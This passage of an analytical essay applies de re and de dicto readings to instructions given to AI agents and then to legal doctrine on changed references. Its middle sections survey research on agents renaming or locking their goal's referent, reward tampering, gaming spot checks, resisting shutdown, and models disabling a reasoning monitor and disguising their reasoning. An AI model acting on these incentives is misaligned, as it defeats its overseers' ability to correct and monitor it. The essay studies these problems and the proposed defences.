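Only the last letter changes, and it determines where to check the price. Fodor and Szabó were writing about reports of wishes, but the same form covers an order whose referent changes if we replace the two situations with two days. Suppose Charley's secretary knows that he wants a coat from a certain range, which sells for £40, and tells a shopping agent, "Buy Charley an inexpensive coat." Before the agent gets to the shop, that range goes up to £200 and a second range drops from £200 to £40.

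| Reading of "an inexpensive coat" | What the agent should buy after the price change |
|---|---|
| De re | the one coat Charley picked out, now £200 |
| De dicto | any coat from the second range, now £40 |
| Fodor's third reading | any coat from the first range, now £200 |

On the third reading, the secretary's description fixes a list at the old prices, and the agent may choose anything on it. A standing order to use "an approved supplier" could work this way if the person who gave it had read the list of suppliers and was content with every firm then on it. A firm added later would not count.

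The example also shows that a description may not come from the principal. "Inexpensive" was the secretary's word, and an agent that switched to the second range to save money would be serving a preference Charley never had. Longer chains of reported attitudes add more possibilities. Fodor found that "Charley hopes that Mary thinks that Jim's best friend is a busdriver" has three readings, depending on whether the description comes from the speaker alone, is also Charley's, or is also one that Charley hopes Mary uses. An agent that receives an order through several people has a similar problem, because any of them may have supplied the description.

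Szabó reports that linguists now widely accept the third reading, but that most think the fourth is an illusion. On the fourth, Mary wants a particular coat that she thinks of as an inexpensive coat, whether or not it is one. The objection is that "Mary wants to buy an inexpensive coat, but it is actually quite expensive" sounds contradictory. Szabó defends the fourth reading with a story about Alex, a paranoid man to whom the police show photographs of his neighbours. Alex identifies 17 of them as terrorists, 11 of whom live across the street, but he doesn't keep count. An officer who did can truthfully report, "Alex believes that eleven terrorists live across the street from him." None of the 11 needs to be a terrorist, and Alex has no belief about the number. The story is fairly convincing for reports of beliefs. An order with the fourth reading would come from a principal who has chosen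 a particular thing because of a mistake about it. An agent that can see the price tag should mention the price before paying.

### Trying to do what the principal wants

The ambiguity also affects the phrase "what the principal wants". In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined an aligned AI as one trying to do what its operator wants it to do, and specified that he meant this de dicto. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that such an AI must act on something like a hypothesis about what the operator wants, and that wanting the same things as the operator isn't enough.

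Christiano gave the example of an AI that goes to buy apples because it thinks its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. On the de re reading, the AI isn't trying to do what the operator wants, because the operator doesn't want apples. On the de dicto reading it is, because it is trying to get whatever the operator wants and is only mistaken about which fruit that is. Christiano counted this AI as aligned, since his definition concerned an assistant's motives and not its knowledge or ability. He thought the de re reading was also defensible, but liked it less because it includes many more problems that he considered less urgent and likely to need different techniques. He later said that he shouldn't have used a definition to argue about priorities, though he still thought the problems were different enough to keep separate.

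One objection is that the de re reading is more natural. People usually judge whether an assistant does what they want by its results, and an AI that correctly works out that its operator wants oranges seems better aligned than one that buys apples while trying to do what its operator wants. Other definitions do look at results. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a conception on which AI systems are aligned when they reliably carry out the tasks their users give them.

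Christiano's definition helps us work out what to fix. An agent that erases the customer records because it didn't know about them needs better information, but an agent that doesn't care what the manager wants will only misuse better information. The manager loses her records in both cases, so before giving an agent access to her disks, she would need to know more than that it is aligned in this sense.

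Under Christiano's definition, an agent that is trying to do what the clerk wants has to find out whether she wants guards for Ames or for whoever is mayor. If she wants them for Ames, the agent should read her order de re, so the definition doesn't tell an agent to read every order de dicto. The de dicto part of the definition matters when her wishes change. An agent that simply adopted her goal on Monday would keep guarding Ames after she stopped wanting it to, while an agent that fits Christiano's definition would stop once it realised she had changed her mind.

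In *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto*, Goetz argues that things get worse if a machine copies human values for itself. Goetz imagines an AI that learns them by inverse reinforcement learning, watching what people do and inferring what they are trying to achieve. It would soon notice that people care about human suffering, but it could take this in three ways. On the *de re* reading, it should care about humans. On the *de dicto* reading, it should care about whatever has the qualities that make humans worth caring about. On the *de se* ("about oneself") reading, it should care about "us", and an AI that adopted this value would care about AIs.

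Goetz considers the de re reading implausible, since it would be an odd coincidence if people had surveyed all the species on Earth and happened to pick their own. Goetz thinks the de se reading is most likely, on evolutionary grounds. The de dicto reading is no safer. In the short story that prompted the argument, an AI adopts this reading, has the relevant qualities to a higher degree than people do, and concludes that AIs should take over as custodians of life on Earth.

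The argument about coincidence concerns how people came to care about people, but a designer could build an AI to care about humans without reproducing that history. Goetz replies that values cut off from their justifications would make the AI inflexible, even fanatical. A better response may be that an assistant needn't copy anyone's values. A robot can learn that a person wants a cookie, and fetch one, without wanting a cookie itself. Goetz answers that "human wants cookie" is too thin an understanding to act on safely, because it leaves out what the person really wants and under what conditions. That is true, but the ignorance is the same kind as in the mistake about apples, and it doesn't give the robot a reason to care about robots instead of people.

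### When the right reading isn't enough

A principal can have both readings in mind. Suppose the clerk ordered the guard because somebody had threatened Ames, and also because the town thinks every mayor should have protection. Her order then amounts to two orders, to guard Ames's house and to guard the house of whoever is mayor. On Monday one team of guards could carry out both, but on Wednesday it takes two. If the firm has only one team, it has to compare her reasons, and a live threat against Ames probably outweighs routine protection for Brook.

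She may also have had neither in mind, perhaps because she wrote the order in a hurry and never thought about elections. Donnellan's test can't settle this case, because her intentions don't distinguish Ames from the office he held. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that artificial agents would need to make sound decisions in unforeseen situations even without "well-formed intentions from a human operator". Her order is a small example of such a situation.

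Sometimes neither reading captures what the speaker meant. The philosopher Delia Graff discusses the sentence "Harry wants to be the mayor of Kenai". Taken de re, it means that Harry wants to be identical to the present mayor, "that very person", and taken de dicto, that he wants to be identical to whoever the mayor turns out to be. The natural reading is presumably that Harry wants the job. Likewise, the clerk may have cared more about the confidential papers that the mayor keeps in the house than about who lived there. If so, the guards should stay at Ames's house until he hands the papers over, and then follow the papers to Brook's.

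Lawyers face the same difficulty. "A knowingly took B's car" can mean that A knowingly took a car which turned out to be B's, or that A knew it was B's. *De Re and De Dicto* (1998), a law review article, goes through twelve cases that depend on which kind of reading is chosen. It suggests that the language supports both readings equally, so courts have to consider policy.

The problem is harder still when the principal had one definite reading in mind but would choose differently if she knew what had changed. Suppose the manager had told the agent, "I mean whichever disk has that name on the night." Her order is clearly de dicto, with late binding, but on Wednesday it still picks out disk B, which holds the customer records. An equally clear order about disk A would have been no safer once the payroll was on it. Interpreting her order more carefully wouldn't prevent either disaster, because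 she wanted to get rid of temporary files, and each reading was only a way of finding them.

But an agent can't simply do whatever its principal would choose if she knew more. If the clerk learned that Brook had been rude about her, she might well prefer to leave Brook's house unguarded, and the firm shouldn't act on that preference. Christiano has said that by "wants" he means some hard-to-define idealisation, not a person's wishes in a narrow sense, which leaves open how much extra information the agent should imagine the principal having. A narrower test is whether the extra information bears on the purpose of the order. Brook's rudeness has nothing to do with why the town guards its mayors, whereas the customer records mean that erasing the disk would no longer do what the manager wanted. To apply this test, the agent has to know the purpose. If the manager had written "erase the disk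 named scratch, which only holds temporary files", the agent would have had a reason to check what was on disk B first.

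## Why an agent may want to control what its goal refers to

So far the agent in the scratch disk story has used whatever names the disks had. But software that can erase a disk can often also rename it, or stop somebody else from renaming it. An agent that looks for the easiest way to achieve its goal may therefore change what the goal refers to, or prevent anyone else from changing it.

Suppose the agent is a maximiser, meaning it scores every available action and takes the one with the highest score. Achieving the goal adds 1 to the score, and erasing a disk subtracts 0.3 for time and wear. Few real agents calculate scores like this, but training that rewards an agent for results pushes it towards the same choices.

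### Moving the name or guarding it

Suppose the agent's goal is "the disk named scratch is empty". It can erase the disk or, for a penalty of 0.1, give the name to a disk that is already empty.

Erase the disk: 1 − 0.3 = 0.7

Move the name to an empty disk: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

So the agent moves the name and leaves the temporary files where they are. Making disks harder to rename would help only if the difficulty of renaming outweighed the 0.3 that the agent saves by not erasing anything.

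If the goal is "disk A is empty", moving the name achieves nothing. The two goals correspond to the *de dicto* and *de re* readings of the manager's order. But suppose the agent's permissions follow the name, so renaming the disks would cut off its access to disk A, and there is an even chance that the manager will rename them before tonight. The agent can lock the list of names at a penalty of 0.1.

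Allow the renaming: 0.5 × (1 − 0.3) + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35

Block the renaming: 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6

The agent locks the list because a renaming could require it to erase a disk it can't reach, not because it has anything against the manager. It would lock the list even if the chance of a renaming were only 15%, because leaving the list alone would then be worth 0.595, which is less than locking it is worth.

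Both incentives appear in published work. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function, its rule for scoring outcomes, with one that always returns the top score. The paper proves that typing the command is the best move for an agent that judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then. An agent that judges the future by its present function, and foresees the effects of the change, leaves the function alone because its future self would no longer care about winning at chess. For the same reason, it would resist its designers if they wanted to correct a badly written function.

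*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that changes who fits a description. The robot hands out wristbands marked "18 AND OVER" at the door of a concert and later sells drinks at the bar. It gains a point for each drink it sells to someone with a wristband, and loses a point if a human spot check finds that it gave a wristband to the wrong person. The spot checks cover only 1% of the audience, so the robot gives everybody a wristband.

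### Scoring by the name the manager would have chosen

A third goal avoids both problems in the disk example. Let *d* be the disk that would have had the name "scratch" tonight if the agent had not interfered with the names, and let the agent's goal be "*d* is empty".

Moving the name to an empty disk no longer helps, because *d* is still the disk that would otherwise have had the name. The agent scores −0.1 if it only moves the name and 0.7 if it erases *d*.

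Blocking the renaming doesn't help either. *d* is disk B if the manager would have given it the name, and disk A otherwise. An agent that leaves the list alone will find the name on *d* in both cases, with permission to erase it, so it scores 0.7. An agent that locks the list still has to empty *d*. If it can work out which disk that is and get access to it, it scores 0.6. If it can only erase disk A, it scores 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.1.

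Armstrong and O'Rourke call this kind of rule a policy counterfactual. They would score the robot's drink sales by whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. Checking everyone would be a poor policy because the robot loses a point for each check, but the robot never has to follow that policy, only predict what would have happened under it.

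*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares all three approaches in one small example. An agent on a grid of squares pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but they mistakenly set its rewards so that it starts out earning points for rocks. If it walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake. It can also walk onto two squares that change its rewards directly. An ordinary reward-maximising agent changes its rewards so that it earns points for both, and collects both. An agent that judges the future by its present rewards, and foresees the correction, avoids the user and collects rocks. A third agent collects diamonds, because it goes by the rewards it would have had if it had walked to the user and stayed there. These results are derived for ideal agents, not observed in training,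 but they closely match the disk calculations. The paper uses the term "reward tampering" for an agent's improper influence on the process that produces its rewards.

The agent could also tamper by choosing whom to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will adopt whatever career a parent recommends. The mother would say banker and the father doctor. Rewards come more easily to bankers, so the child asks the mother. The paper calls a learning process "riggable" if the learner can push it towards an easier goal, and "uninfluenceable" if what it learns depends only on facts outside its control. If both parents would give the same answer, the child can learn it but can't change it by choosing whom to ask. An agent that is unsure which disk to erase could rig the answer by asking the administrator instead of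 the manager, because the administrator is likely to pick the smaller disk.

### What the counterfactual leaves out

This rule requires a definite answer to what the manager would have done if the agent hadn't interfered. Suppose "hadn't interfered" means the agent had done nothing at all. Then nobody would have erased disk A on Monday, it would have filled up by Wednesday, and the manager would have given the name to disk C, which had some space left. The agent would therefore have to erase disk C, although nobody has actually renamed anything. A better comparison is an agent that erases the scratch disk every night and never touches the names. Somebody has to choose this comparison, and Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend the method only where there is a suitable default policy.

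Even a sensible default can lead the agent to ignore a real correction. Suppose the agent reports errors on disk A, and the manager responds by giving the name to disk B. If an agent following the default would not have sent the report, the manager would not have moved the name, so the rule keeps the agent on disk A. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise say that the policy counterfactual does not help people who want actual control over the agent.

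The rule gives the agent no reason to interfere with the names, but it doesn't ensure that they are correct, so it also fails if the manager renames the disks by mistake. If she forgot about the nightly job during a tidy-up, she would have made the same mistake whatever the agent did. So *d* is disk B, and the agent scores 0.7 for destroying the customer records.

Another approach, called utility indifference, is to compensate the agent when somebody redirects it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) explains that an agent that shuts down should receive the reward it would have expected if it had kept running. In the disk example, an agent whose goal is to empty disk A would receive 0.7 if a renaming cut off its access. Allowing the renaming would then be worth 0.7 and blocking it 0.6, so the agent would leave the list alone.

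The amount of compensation has to be right, however. With compensation of only 0.4, allowing the renaming is worth 0.55, so the agent blocks it. With compensation of 1, the agent would rather lose access than do its job, so it will try to cause the renaming. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows that a naive version, which calculates the compensation only once the agent has reached the shutdown button, can give the agent a reason to avoid the button. Compensation also gives the agent no reason to do anything useful after the renaming, so the designers still have to supply a new goal. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the similar, more general point that designers can always make an agent indifferent to something, if necessary by removing everything it cares about, but they also want the agent to be useful.

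### When the agent's model of the world changes

In all these cases a person or the agent changes a name. A goal can also lose its referent because the agent learns that the things the goal refers to don't exist. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is a model of what exists. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then switches from classical to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms.

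De Blanc worked through a much simpler example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost cell. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. Most people would say it should still go to the right end, but its goal refers to a cell in the old model, and the new model has no such cell.

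De Blanc's solution is to translate each state in the new model into a probability distribution over states in the old one. If φ(*o* | *s*) is the probability that new state *s* translates to old state *o*, and *U*(*o*) is the old score, the new score is

*U*′(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) *U*(*o*), summed over all the old states *o*.

To find φ, a program looks for a pair of translations, from new to old and back again, that let each model predict the other as accurately as possible. It translates a state into the other model, predicts there what moving left or right would do, translates the result back, and compares it with the original model's prediction. It also compares what the agent would see. The program starts with random translations and keeps adjusting them to reduce the errors. The best of ten runs gave this result:

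| Cell in the five-cell corridor | Cell in the four-cell corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

Cell 5 therefore scores 1 and the others score 0, as most people would expect. The method looks less natural for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, cell 2 would now score 1 and cell 3 about 0.5, but it is unclear why standing in the middle should count as half a success.

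De Blanc described the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and takes too much computation for large ones. But the method stops the agent from picking a translation just because it makes the goal easy to achieve, an advantage de Blanc didn't emphasise. The program chooses the translation by comparing the two models, without using the agent's goal.

An agent should respond differently to changes of this kind than to changes the principal makes. Suppose the agent discovers that "disk A" is a storage area spread across several drives, some of which also hold the payroll. The manager may not know about the drives, and she hasn't made a decision for the agent to interpret. The agent should therefore look for the closest thing to its old goal in the new model, which is presumably to clear the storage area and leave the rest of the drives alone. When the manager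 renames the disks, by contrast, disk A still exists and the old goal still makes sense, but the agent doesn't know whether she still wants it.

An agent could do harm by mistaking either one for the other. If it treated the renaming as an ontological crisis, it would translate its old goal into the new names and keep erasing the same disk, even if she had renamed the disks to stop it. If it treated its discovery about the drives as a new instruction, it might conclude that she had ordered it to erase the payroll.

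### Stable pointers

The name "scratch" is a problem because the agent can change what it refers to. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses a more general version of this problem. Programmers who can't write down what they want might press a button to reward an agent whenever it does something they like. If the agent's goal is to get rewards from the button, its best plan is to take control of the button. In an alternative proposed by Daniel Dewey, the agent evaluates its plans with its current scoring mechanism, so a plan to tamper with the mechanism gets a low score. But if the mechanism gives high scores for satisfying human preferences, the agent might still give people a drug that makes them want nothing except the drug.

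Demski and Garrabrant want "stable pointers" to what people value, which would refer to those values indirectly without giving the agent a reason to tamper with whatever they refer to. They wonder whether the problem is a confusion between using an expression and mentioning it, as with "erase scratch" and "erase the disk named scratch", but they don't think this diagnosis suggests an obvious remedy.

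Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* explains why examples may not fix the referent either. Suppose somebody wants an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person shows it various objects, and another presses a button whenever there is a strawberry on the pedestal. The AI could learn that the goal is to have a strawberry there, to make the second person think there is one, or to have the button pressed. With the second goal, it might make a convincing plastic strawberry. With the third, it might build a robot to press the button.

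More examples can make this worse. Suppose the second person slips on a banana peel and presses the button when there is a scarf on the pedestal. That example fits the goal "whatever presses the button" but not "strawberry". The more the AI understands about how people produce the labels, the better the wrong goal fits the data. Experiments don't help either, because if the AI presses the button itself to test whether this counts as success, the result is positive. Similarly, an agent that moved the name "scratch" to an empty disk and then checked whether the disk named scratch was empty would find that it had succeeded.

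Arbital suggests that the AI could stay close to the original examples, perhaps by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket, or could describe the possible goals to people and ask which one they meant. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* considers having the AI first learn a model of the world and then learn which states of that model count as success. An AI that had learned to build bridges this way would not count playing a video of a bridge to its own camera as success. If its model changed, it could relearn the goal from the same examples, which would also help with ontological crises. But the goal "the situations that people labelled as bridge-building in my training data" would still fit the examples at least as well as "bridge-building". More examples cannot rule this out, because each new one becomes part of the training data. Demski tentatively suggests asking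 people about imaginary worlds in which nobody is labelling anything. The AI would have to describe those worlds in terms that people understand, which is itself a hard problem.

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that the difficulty begins with people's own models of the world. People mostly care about what statisticians call latent variables, which are things they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether a stranger is really happy. A person's values are defined in terms of the latent variables in that person's model, and the model may be wrong. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do about that wish. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model.

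An AI can't avoid the problem by relying on people's judgements of what they see. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. People rank worlds low when mass graves appear in the news, so the AI concludes that mass killings should stay out of the news.

Wentworth considers this the main conceptual obstacle to AI alignment. That seems too pessimistic for the nightly erasing job. "Temporary file" is also a category in the manager's head, meaning roughly a file that nobody will need again, but she and the agent could probably agree on a workable definition. Agreeing on a definition of "what the manager wants" is much harder.

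### Whether uncertainty keeps an agent deferential

One proposal is to make that phrase the goal and leave the agent uncertain about what the phrase refers to. Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI call this an assistance game. The agent tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing what they are, and treats what the person says and does as evidence about them.

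Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the manager wants disk B erased. Ignoring the effort involved, erasing it is worth 1 if she does and −10 if she doesn't. Erasing the disk without asking is therefore worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, and leaving it alone is worth 0. Announcing the plan and giving her the chance to stop it is worth 0.8, assuming she knows what she wants. So the agent defers to her even without a rule requiring it.

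The advantage of deferring shrinks as the agent learns more. If it becomes 99.9% sure that she wants the disk erased, going ahead is worth 0.989 and announcing the plan is worth 0.999. If waiting for her reply reduces the value by more than 0.01, the agent won't wait, which is reasonable if its confidence is justified.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute object that an AI's uncertainty about its goal may not be enough to make it accept being switched off. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates their argument, known as the problem of fully updated deference, with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, so it has a reason to ask people, but it has no reason to let them switch it off. Once it has learned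 all it can from them, it has no further use for their opinion. It can foresee this from the start, so it has a reason to resist being switched off even while it is still uncertain.

The agent could make the same mistake about the disks. Suppose it starts out assuming that the manager wants either disk A or disk B erased, and doesn't allow for her wanting neither. If she shouts "stop" as it begins erasing disk B, it will take this as strong evidence that she wants disk A erased.

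Russell replied that such examples depend on absurd starting assumptions. An AI should always give some probability to what people really want, and the evidence will then gradually lead it there. Even if its idea of their preferences ended up 0.1% off, they would still get at least 99.9% of the benefit, which is probably far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops listening when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth the trouble, which can happen before it is certain. He also thought any learning rule people now know how to write would settle on something far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that never needed correcting, but it would not make the AI accept correction if its designers had left out a line of code.

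The blog post concludes that the two sides disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. That seems right, and Yudkowsky's objection is stronger on this point. Uncertainty makes an agent defer only on what it is uncertain about, and its designers may not know what they have left out. Russell's 99.9% measures the error by how much benefit people lose, but a small omission from the agent's assumptions, such as the possibility that the manager wants neither disk erased, can cause a large loss.

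### The corrigibility transformation

If uncertainty isn't enough, designers could try to build acceptance of corrections into the goal itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) offers a method that makes almost any goal corrigible, which here means that the agent has no incentive to avoid goal changes made through designated channels.

The method first lets the agent refuse any change without penalty. An agent that can do this has no reason to use resources to prevent people from sending changes. Each possible action has two versions, one that refuses changes and one that accepts them. The designers reward each action according to how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had refused changes, whether or not it actually refuses. They then add a small bonus for accepting.

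In symbols, let *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse) be the long-run score that the agent predicts under its original goal if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and refuses changes. The new reward is

*R*(*s*, *a*, refuse) = *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse)

*R*(*s*, *a*, accept) = *Q*(*s*, *a*, refuse) + δ

where δ is the bonus. Apply this to the agent whose goal is to empty disk A, treat the manager's renaming as a change to that goal, and let δ be 0.05:

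| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the list alone and refuse the change | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Leave the list alone and accept the change | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Lock the list and refuse the change | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lock the list and accept the change | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The agent now leaves the list alone and accepts the renaming if it comes. It must also care only about its immediate reward, since otherwise it would want to protect its future rewards from changes. This doesn't make it short-sighted about the disks, because the prediction *Q* already accounts for later consequences. The agent receives its reward when it chooses an action, before carrying it out, so the action can't tamper with the reward.

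Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that the agent performs as well as before until somebody sends a change. The proof assumes that the original goal assigns no value to its own survival, and that the agent's goal affects the world only through the agent's actions. If locking the list carried no penalty, it would score the same 0.75 as leaving the list alone, so designers also have to make sure that interfering always lowers the score at least a little.

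Hudson presented *Corrigibility Transformation* at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, with tests on simulated grids and on language models. In one grid, an agent had to cross a square that would send it a legitimate shutdown signal 90% of the time, unless it first pressed a button to disable the square. Agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89% to 92% of training runs, about as often as the signal came. Agents with four other designs accepted it in fewer than 10%. One of those designs made it impossible to refuse shutdown, and in 63% to 80% of runs those agents pressed the button instead, because they had the same incentive as an agent that locks the list of names.

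In another grid, agents collected fruit, and picking certain fruit changed their goal. Agents with the transformed goal accepted the change in 95% to 98% of episodes, while ordinary agents accepted it in about 5%.

The language-model test is less convincing. Hudson gave three models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it caught them. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they switched it off 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to almost nothing. But Hudson stated the transformed goal in the prompt, which told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor". The other prompts told them to avoid getting caught. So the results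 may show only that the models followed instructions. Hudson suggests applying the transformation in training, which would be a better test.

In the scratch disk example, the transformation also leaves the designers to decide which channels carry legitimate changes to the agent's goal. If the list of disk names is one of these channels, the agent will accept the manager's accidental renaming as readily as a deliberate one. If it isn't, the agent has no reason to accept either, and the manager will have to tell it separately that she wants a different disk erased.

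## Legal rules for instructions whose subject has been redefined

Courts and legislatures have been deciding for two centuries when an old text should follow a change in what it names. Statutes and contracts often outlast the things they mention, and by the time a dispute reaches a judge, the people who wrote the text may be dead or may disagree about what they meant. The law therefore needs rules for choosing a referent without their help and for deciding who bears the loss when the choice surprises someone.

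### Static and dynamic references

An Illinois law of 1887 required jury commissioners to list "all electors" between twenty-one and sixty. Women in Illinois gained the vote in 1913. In 1925 the state's Supreme Court held that the lists should still exclude women, because the legislature had meant electors as the law defined them in 1887.

Lawyers call a reference to another rule static if it means the rule as it stood when the legislature wrote the text, which amounts to early binding. A dynamic reference includes later amendments, like late binding, and drafters often signal it with the phrase "as amended from time to time". Many laws refer to other laws without any such phrase, which can make it unclear which version applies.

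*Repairing the Reference Canon* (Hartnett, 2025) traces how American courts have interpreted laws that refer to other laws that later change. Under the rule the US Supreme Court stated in 2019, a reference to a general subject, such as "the tax laws", is dynamic, meaning that it follows later changes. But a law that refers to another by title or section number, such as "section 12 of the Tax Act", "cuts and pastes the referenced statute as it existed" when the referring law was enacted.

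Earlier courts treated all references as static. In 1801 Congress gave a new court in Washington the same powers as the country's other circuit courts, and a year later it cut back the other courts' powers. The Supreme Court held in 1838 that the Washington court had kept the broader powers of 1801. Chief Justice Taney dissented because he thought Congress had obviously wanted the Washington court's powers to change with the others'. Hartnett suggests that the majority's approach suited the books judges had. These printed Acts of Congress by date, and no code combined them, so reading an old Act as first passed was much easier than searching later volumes for amendments. Judges now use a code that includes the amendments, so the old wording is harder to find.

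A static reference can also defeat the purpose of the law that contains it. In 1789, Congress told federal courts to follow the procedure of the state they sat in, which let lawyers use the practices they knew. The courts took this to mean state procedure as it stood in 1789. After New York adopted a new code in 1848, federal courts there were supposed to keep using rules that the state's own courts had dropped. Congress made the reference dynamic in 1872.

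According to Hartnett, a drafter who refers to another law only to avoid copying it out wants a static reference, because a copy would not change when the original did, while a drafter who wants the two laws to keep working together wants a dynamic one. He argues that references in today's federal code should normally include later amendments, with special treatment for provisions that Congress has repealed or renumbered. This exception matters when applying his proposal to names. After an amendment, "section 10" refers to a newer version of the same rule, but after a renumbering it may refer to a rule about something else, just as the name "scratch" came to refer to something else.

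Even a dynamic reference needs a date to settle which version applies. A federal law sets a minimum of fifteen years in prison for people who illegally possess a gun after three convictions for serious drug offences. A state conviction counts if it involved a drug on a federal list, which the Attorney General updates every year. In *Brown v. United States* (2024), the government wanted to use the list from the time of the state drug crime. One defendant wanted the list from the time of the gun offence, and another wanted the list from the day of sentencing. The government won six to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Brown v. United States*. Hartnett points out that nobody argued for the list as it stood in 1986, when Congress wrote the reference, even though specific references are usually static and the majority found it hard to see this one as anything but specific. An office worker told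 to charge customers "the current price" has the same problem when an order arrives in May, the price changes, and the order ships in June.

### An area that voted dry

Texas lets counties, cities and small court districts called justice precincts vote on whether to allow alcohol sales. An area that bans them is "dry" and one that allows them is "wet". Voters in Houston Heights, then a separate city, made it dry in September 1912. In February 1918 they voted to dissolve their city and join Houston, which was wet. The whole state went dry the next year. When it lifted its ban in stages in the 1930s, it kept the bans that local areas had voted for earlier.

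John and Savo Plainos had a state licence to sell beer on West 19th Street, inside the old city limits of Houston Heights. In *Houchins v. Plainos* (1937), Justice Critz, writing for the Texas Supreme Court, held that the area was still dry. He reasoned that the people of Houston Heights had voted on a merger and "did not vote on local option at all". Texas law provided one way to lift a local ban, a vote on alcohol in the same area that had adopted it, and a vote on another matter could not lift the ban indirectly. Houston Heights had not existed as a city for almost twenty years, but Critz held that it still existed for the purpose of holding a vote on alcohol.

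So the old referent applied, and the sellers bore the loss. Their licence didn't help them, because both sides had agreed that it was valid only if the shop was in a wet area.

The same rule was awkward for justice precincts, whose boundaries counties regularly redraw. In a 1990 opinion, the Texas Attorney General noted that his office had once concluded that a redrawn precinct could vote within its new boundaries, but he could find no court decision to support this. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2013), counties therefore had to reconstruct precinct lines that could be decades old and fit modern voting districts to them, which was the reason for changing the law. Since 2013, precincts have voted within their current boundaries, as the Texas Secretary of State's *Local Option Liquor Elections* explains.

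Suppose a precinct containing the villages of Elm and Oak voted to ban alcohol sales in 1950, and the county later redrew it to contain Oak and Pine. The ban still covers Elm and Oak and does not extend to Pine. Before 2013, only the voters of Elm and Oak together could have lifted it. Now the voters of Oak and Pine can lift it in Oak. Elm remains dry until Elm's new precinct votes to lift the ban, under the statute in FindLaw's *Change in Precinct Boundaries*.

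Texas thus treats the reach of an old decision separately from the power to reverse it. The ban stays on the land that voted for it, while the power to lift it passes to whoever shares a precinct with that land today. The difficulty of checking decided only who can lift the ban. Giving every precinct a single status within its new boundaries would have been just as easy, but then a clerk redrawing a map would have opened or closed bars without a vote. The state has since made some exceptions for land that cities annex, listed in Public.Law's *Tex. Alcoh. Bev. Code Section 251.72*, so a town in the position of Houston Heights might not get the same answer today.

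### A phone number with a new subscriber

In Justia's *Soppet v. Enhanced Recovery Co., LLC* (2012), AT&T's customers had agreed to receive calls on their mobile numbers, and AT&T hired a debt collector, Enhanced Recovery, to call those who owed it money. The collector's machine dialled the numbers automatically until a person answered. Some customers had given up their numbers, and the machine kept calling the new subscribers. A federal law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, prohibits such calls without the consent of the "called party". Two of the new subscribers sued on behalf of everyone in their position and asked for the statutory penalty of $500 a call.

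Enhanced Recovery argued that the "called party" was the person it had meant to reach, or the speaker's referent in Kripke's terms. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that it was the number's current subscriber. According to Courthouse News, Judge Easterbrook noted that the Act uses "called party" seven times and that four of these unmistakably mean the current subscriber. One of the others means whoever answers the phone.

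He also explained why the former customer's consent was no defence. Nobody has a property right in a phone number, so nobody can give permanent permission to call it. In a passage that the Wisconsin Law Journal (2012) quotes, he wrote that the customer's authority to consent "lapses when Cell Number is reassigned", so the permission does not cover calls to the new person.

The caller bears the loss, even if it made an honest mistake. Troutman's *TCPA* reports that Enhanced Recovery said it had not known about the reassignments. The old customer's consent still didn't cover calls to the new subscriber. The new subscriber had no way to prevent the first call and often had to pay for it, though the rule can seem harsh on a company with no easy way to learn who has a number. The FCC later created a database of reassigned numbers to address the caller's difficulty.

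### A name and an account number that don't match

A payment order usually identifies the payee by both name and account number. Section 4A-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have adopted, covers orders in which the name and number identify different people.

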